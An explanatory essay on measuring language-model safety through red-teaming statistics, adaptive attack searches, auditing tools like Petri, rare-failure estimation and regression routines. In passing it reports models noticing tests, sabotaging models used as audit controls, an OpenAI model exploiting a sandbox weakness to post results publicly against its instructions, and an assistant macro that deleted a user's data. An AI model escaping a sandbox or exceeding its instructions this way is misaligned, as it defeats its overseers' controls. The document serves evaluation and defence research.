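Self-play is mainly a training method, and its attacker is poorly suited to evaluating the finished model. If the attacker's success rate falls during training, the defender may have improved or the attacker may have got worse. The attacker was also trained mostly against earlier versions of the defender. To evaluate the finished model, a developer should freeze it and run a new search for attacks against it.

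### What a successful search shows

A successful search proves that a failure is possible, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that this is different from estimating its probability. Suppose a tester tries 1,000 inputs once each, and the model has a 1% chance of failing on each one. About ten inputs will produce a failure, and each of those will appear to fail 100% of the time. If the tester collects 100 new responses to each, the measured rate will drop to about 1%. The responses that led the tester to choose an input shouldn't count toward that input's failure rate.

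This second measurement gives the failure rate on the inputs the tester found. To estimate how many users will encounter the failure, the developer also needs to know how often people send such inputs, which the search can't show.

Success rates from different searches are also hard to compare. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, discuss an earlier study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two methods on the same Llama 2 model. The first method collected 392 responses to each request and tried to pick out a harmful one, while the second collected only one. If a model gives a harmful response 1% of the time, the chance of at least one in 392 is

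1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 98%

Much of the difference could therefore come from the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times, with a setting that made its answers very random. For 83% of the requests, at least one response counted as a success. Another study had reported 31% with one response per request, although it used a different judge.

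The tester's design matters as well as the number of attempts. In Huang and colleagues' harmful-text task, Qwen3-14B failed 96% of the time against the one-message tester but 30% against the two-message tester, because the second tester was harder to train. Mistral ranked second-safest of the five models with one message and least safe, by a wide margin, with two. If a developer reports only one of these results, it reflects the tester as much as the model.

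Results are more informative when they include how the number of distinct failures grows with the search budget, how many responses were sampled per input, and what counted as a failure. If the same search first makes one model fail after 50 queries and another after 5,000, the second is probably harder to break. Repeating the search a few times would show how much of that difference was due to chance.

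### The tester's own habits

The tester is also a reference model, because its outputs become the test. An adaptive test that does not take its prompts from an old model's failures can therefore still depend on another model's prediction of what a user would say.

Trained testers tend to repeat whatever works. In Huang and colleagues' study, the tester usually settled on a single pattern for each tested model. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, one tactic accounted for 86% of its attacks, even though its starting requests were varied. With self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. A thousand successes by an attacker that relies mostly on one tactic might all reveal the same weakness. The developer could fix it and see the success rate collapse, but learn little about the model's other weaknesses.

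Anthropic found that Petri's prompted auditor often did things that wouldn't happen in real use, which can reveal to the tested model that it is in a test. For Petri 2.0, researchers rewrote the seeds and added a classifier that flags unrealistic messages for the auditor to revise. Together, these changes led to a median 47% drop in how often Claude models mentioned being tested.

They also had the side effect of reducing how often several models took drastic actions on their own initiative. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the planted opportunities came later and were less obvious, so some models had missed them. The models themselves were unchanged, so the drop was not an improvement in safety.

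An add-on called Dish removes some of the auditor's influence by running the tested model with the system prompt and tools from its real product, though the auditor still plays the user. Petri 2.0 uses testers from different developers, which at least shows whether a result depends on one of them. Petri's ranking of models agrees closely with one based on ordinary WildChat conversations. That gives some reassurance about comparisons between models, but not about how often models behave a given way.

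### What an unsuccessful search shows

A search that finds nothing is useful only if it would probably have found something in a dangerous model. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, explains this using two probabilities. Suppose a search finds a harmful response in 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. A clean result is then nine times as likely from an acceptable model (90%) as from a dangerous one (10%). If the search still finds something in 90% of dangerous models but also in 85% of acceptable ones, a clean result is only 1.5 times as likely from an acceptable model (15% against 10%), so it is much weaker evidence that the model is acceptable.

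Kaur also argues that a whole adaptive campaign counts as one trial. An expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each based on the last reply, hasn't run 100 independent tests. A second trial requires starting again with a different tester or random seed and no shared information. This seems right, and it means that "no failures in 10,000 adaptive attempts" doesn't justify the small upper limit on the failure rate that 10,000 random samples would give.

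Evaluators can estimate the first probability by running the search on a model with a known problem, called a *positive control*. Anthropic did this with three models that were saboteurs and some that weren't. Its automated auditing agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A human auditor who also read some of the transcripts by hand caught the other two. Three models are far too few to estimate a detection rate. But if the agent's true detection rate were one in three, a clean automated audit would be at most 1.5 times as likely for a harmless model as for a saboteur.

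### Getting a rate from targeted samples

A developer can concentrate on risky inputs and still estimate an overall failure rate if the inputs come from real traffic and the developer knows each group of inputs' share of that traffic. Statisticians call this *stratified sampling*.

Suppose a cheap filter flags 1% of conversations as risky. The model fails in 2% of those and in 0.001% of the rest. The overall failure rate is

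0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.001% ≈ 0.021%

With 10,000 conversations drawn completely at random, the developer would expect about two failures, and the standard error would be 0.0145 percentage points. That is more than two thirds of the rate itself. If the developer instead takes 5,000 random conversations from each group, the standard error is

√(0.01² × 0.02 × 0.98 / 5,000 + 0.99² × 0.00001 × 0.99999 / 5,000) ≈ 0.0048 percentage points

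Purely random sampling would need about 89,000 conversations to do as well. The filter doesn't have to be very accurate for this to work, because the weights of 1% and 99% correct for the oversampling. A better filter only makes the estimate more precise.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the conversations the filter didn't flag. For these numbers, the best split is about 3,100 flagged conversations and 6,900 others, which lowers the standard error slightly, to 0.0045 points. Sampling all 10,000 from the flagged group would leave the developer with no information about 99% of the traffic.

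The standard error doesn't reflect how uncertain the failure rate among unflagged conversations is. The 5,000 unflagged conversations will most likely contain no failures. The developer can then say with 95% confidence only that the unflagged failure rate is below about 0.06%, which would allow an overall rate of nearly 0.08%. Stratifying gives a good estimate if the filter flags most of the failures, but a modest sample can't prove that it does.

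This correction doesn't apply to inputs that Petri or a trained tester generates, because their share of traffic is unknown. But if those inputs expose a new kind of failure, the developer can still write a filter for similar conversations, measure how common they are and sample them as a separate group.

A similar method works for the randomness in a model's responses. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* describes making an unsafe version of the tested model, sampling its responses to a chosen prompt and reweighting them. This matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The unsafe version is a reference model that fails often, so importance sampling can use it to estimate the probability of rare failures.

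Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, get their failure-prone model by reversing the effect of fine-tuning. At each token, they combine the probabilities from the base model M and the fine-tuned model N:

log p_α = log p_M + α × (log p_M − log p_N) − log Z

Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Setting α to −1 gives the fine-tuned model, and setting it to 0 gives the base model. Higher values move the model further from what fine-tuning taught, so the failures that fine-tuning suppressed become more common. The researchers measure the failure rate at a high α, use the token probabilities of the failing responses to work out how fast the rate changes, and extrapolate back to −1.

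In the main example, Qwen3-8B had been fine-tuned to write a secure comparison of two secret codes. A sample of 2,000 responses typically contained no mistakes. At α = 4.5, the model made 124 mistakes in 1,024 responses, enough to estimate how the rate changes. In 37 of 41 test cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the rate from direct sampling. The extrapolation assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate changes almost linearly, which held well enough in these cases but isn't guaranteed in general. It also requires both models' full token probabilities, so it suits developers and people who study open models.

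Evaluators can also extrapolate from the highest failure scores in a test set to a much larger number of queries. According to *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, these forecasts tend to be too high, which is the safer error, but they can be too low if the test set lacks a rare kind of failure that occurs in real traffic. An adaptive search is one way to find the missing kind.

### A working routine

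No single test does all of this, so a developer needs to run several and report their results separately. Averaging them into one safety score would combine failure rates with search results, and the score would change whenever the mix of tests changed.

A **fixed core set** gives every release the same prompts, which makes small differences between releases easier to detect. The developer should rerun the previous release alongside the new one, with the same judge and settings. Closely related prompts provide less information than the same number of independent ones. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between their results. With ten prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 prompts are equivalent to about 526 independent ones.

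At each checkpoint, the developer also needs fresh responses from the current model in a random sample of recent conversations, weighted toward risky ones. People label some of the responses, including some that the judge passed. This is the only part of the routine that estimates a failure rate in use, so it shouldn't be cut when time is short.

The next step is an **adaptive search** with a budget fixed in advance. Running the same search on the previous release provides a baseline, and running it on a model with a known fault shows whether the search can find it. Starting at least one search from scratch is worthwhile because a tester that begins with prompts that worked last month may never try other kinds.

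Real use will still reveal failures that all of these tests missed, and **those incidents should become new test cases**. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an incident that shows why. An internal model was working on a public benchmark for training a small language model quickly. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, and posted the results publicly.

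Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions, so a collection of their failures could not have contained this one. A test that stopped after ten minutes would also have missed it, even if it had run the newer model. OpenAI paused access, built adversarial tests from such incidents, and added a monitor that follows a whole run instead of judging each action separately.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the ones they missed were minor. As with saved attacks, one clean replay proves little, because the model doesn't try the same thing every time. OpenAI restored limited access and, several weeks later, had seen no serious attempt to get around the safeguards.

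Incidents don't have to be this dramatic, and users often don't report them. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) used models to find ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood got worse and to judge whether the assistant was to blame. In one, the assistant responded to an ambiguous request with a spreadsheet macro that deleted entire rows, and the user lost data. Such conversations were about twice as likely as others to break OpenAI's rules for its models. Because this increase is modest, the method is more useful for finding new kinds of failure than for reducing the number of labels needed.

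A good test case includes the whole situation that led to the incident, not just the last message, and has a pass criterion set in advance. Developers can write several variants and keep some out of training. Once a new model replaces the one that caused the incident, the case is useful only for regression testing.

Finally, **items that have become uninformative should leave the core set**. Kim, Gu and colleagues warn in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) that near-perfect benchmark scores can hide important differences in reliability. A model that is right 99.9% of the time fails a hundred times as often as one that is right 99.999% of the time. But on a test with 500 independent items, the less reliable model still gets a perfect score about 61% of the time. Items also become uninformative when developers train on them or when people can't agree on the right answer.

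Retired items can go into a regression set that the developer runs occasionally. For one release, the developer should run both the old and new core sets on both the old and new models. Otherwise, a drop in the score could mean either that the model got worse or that the questions got harder.
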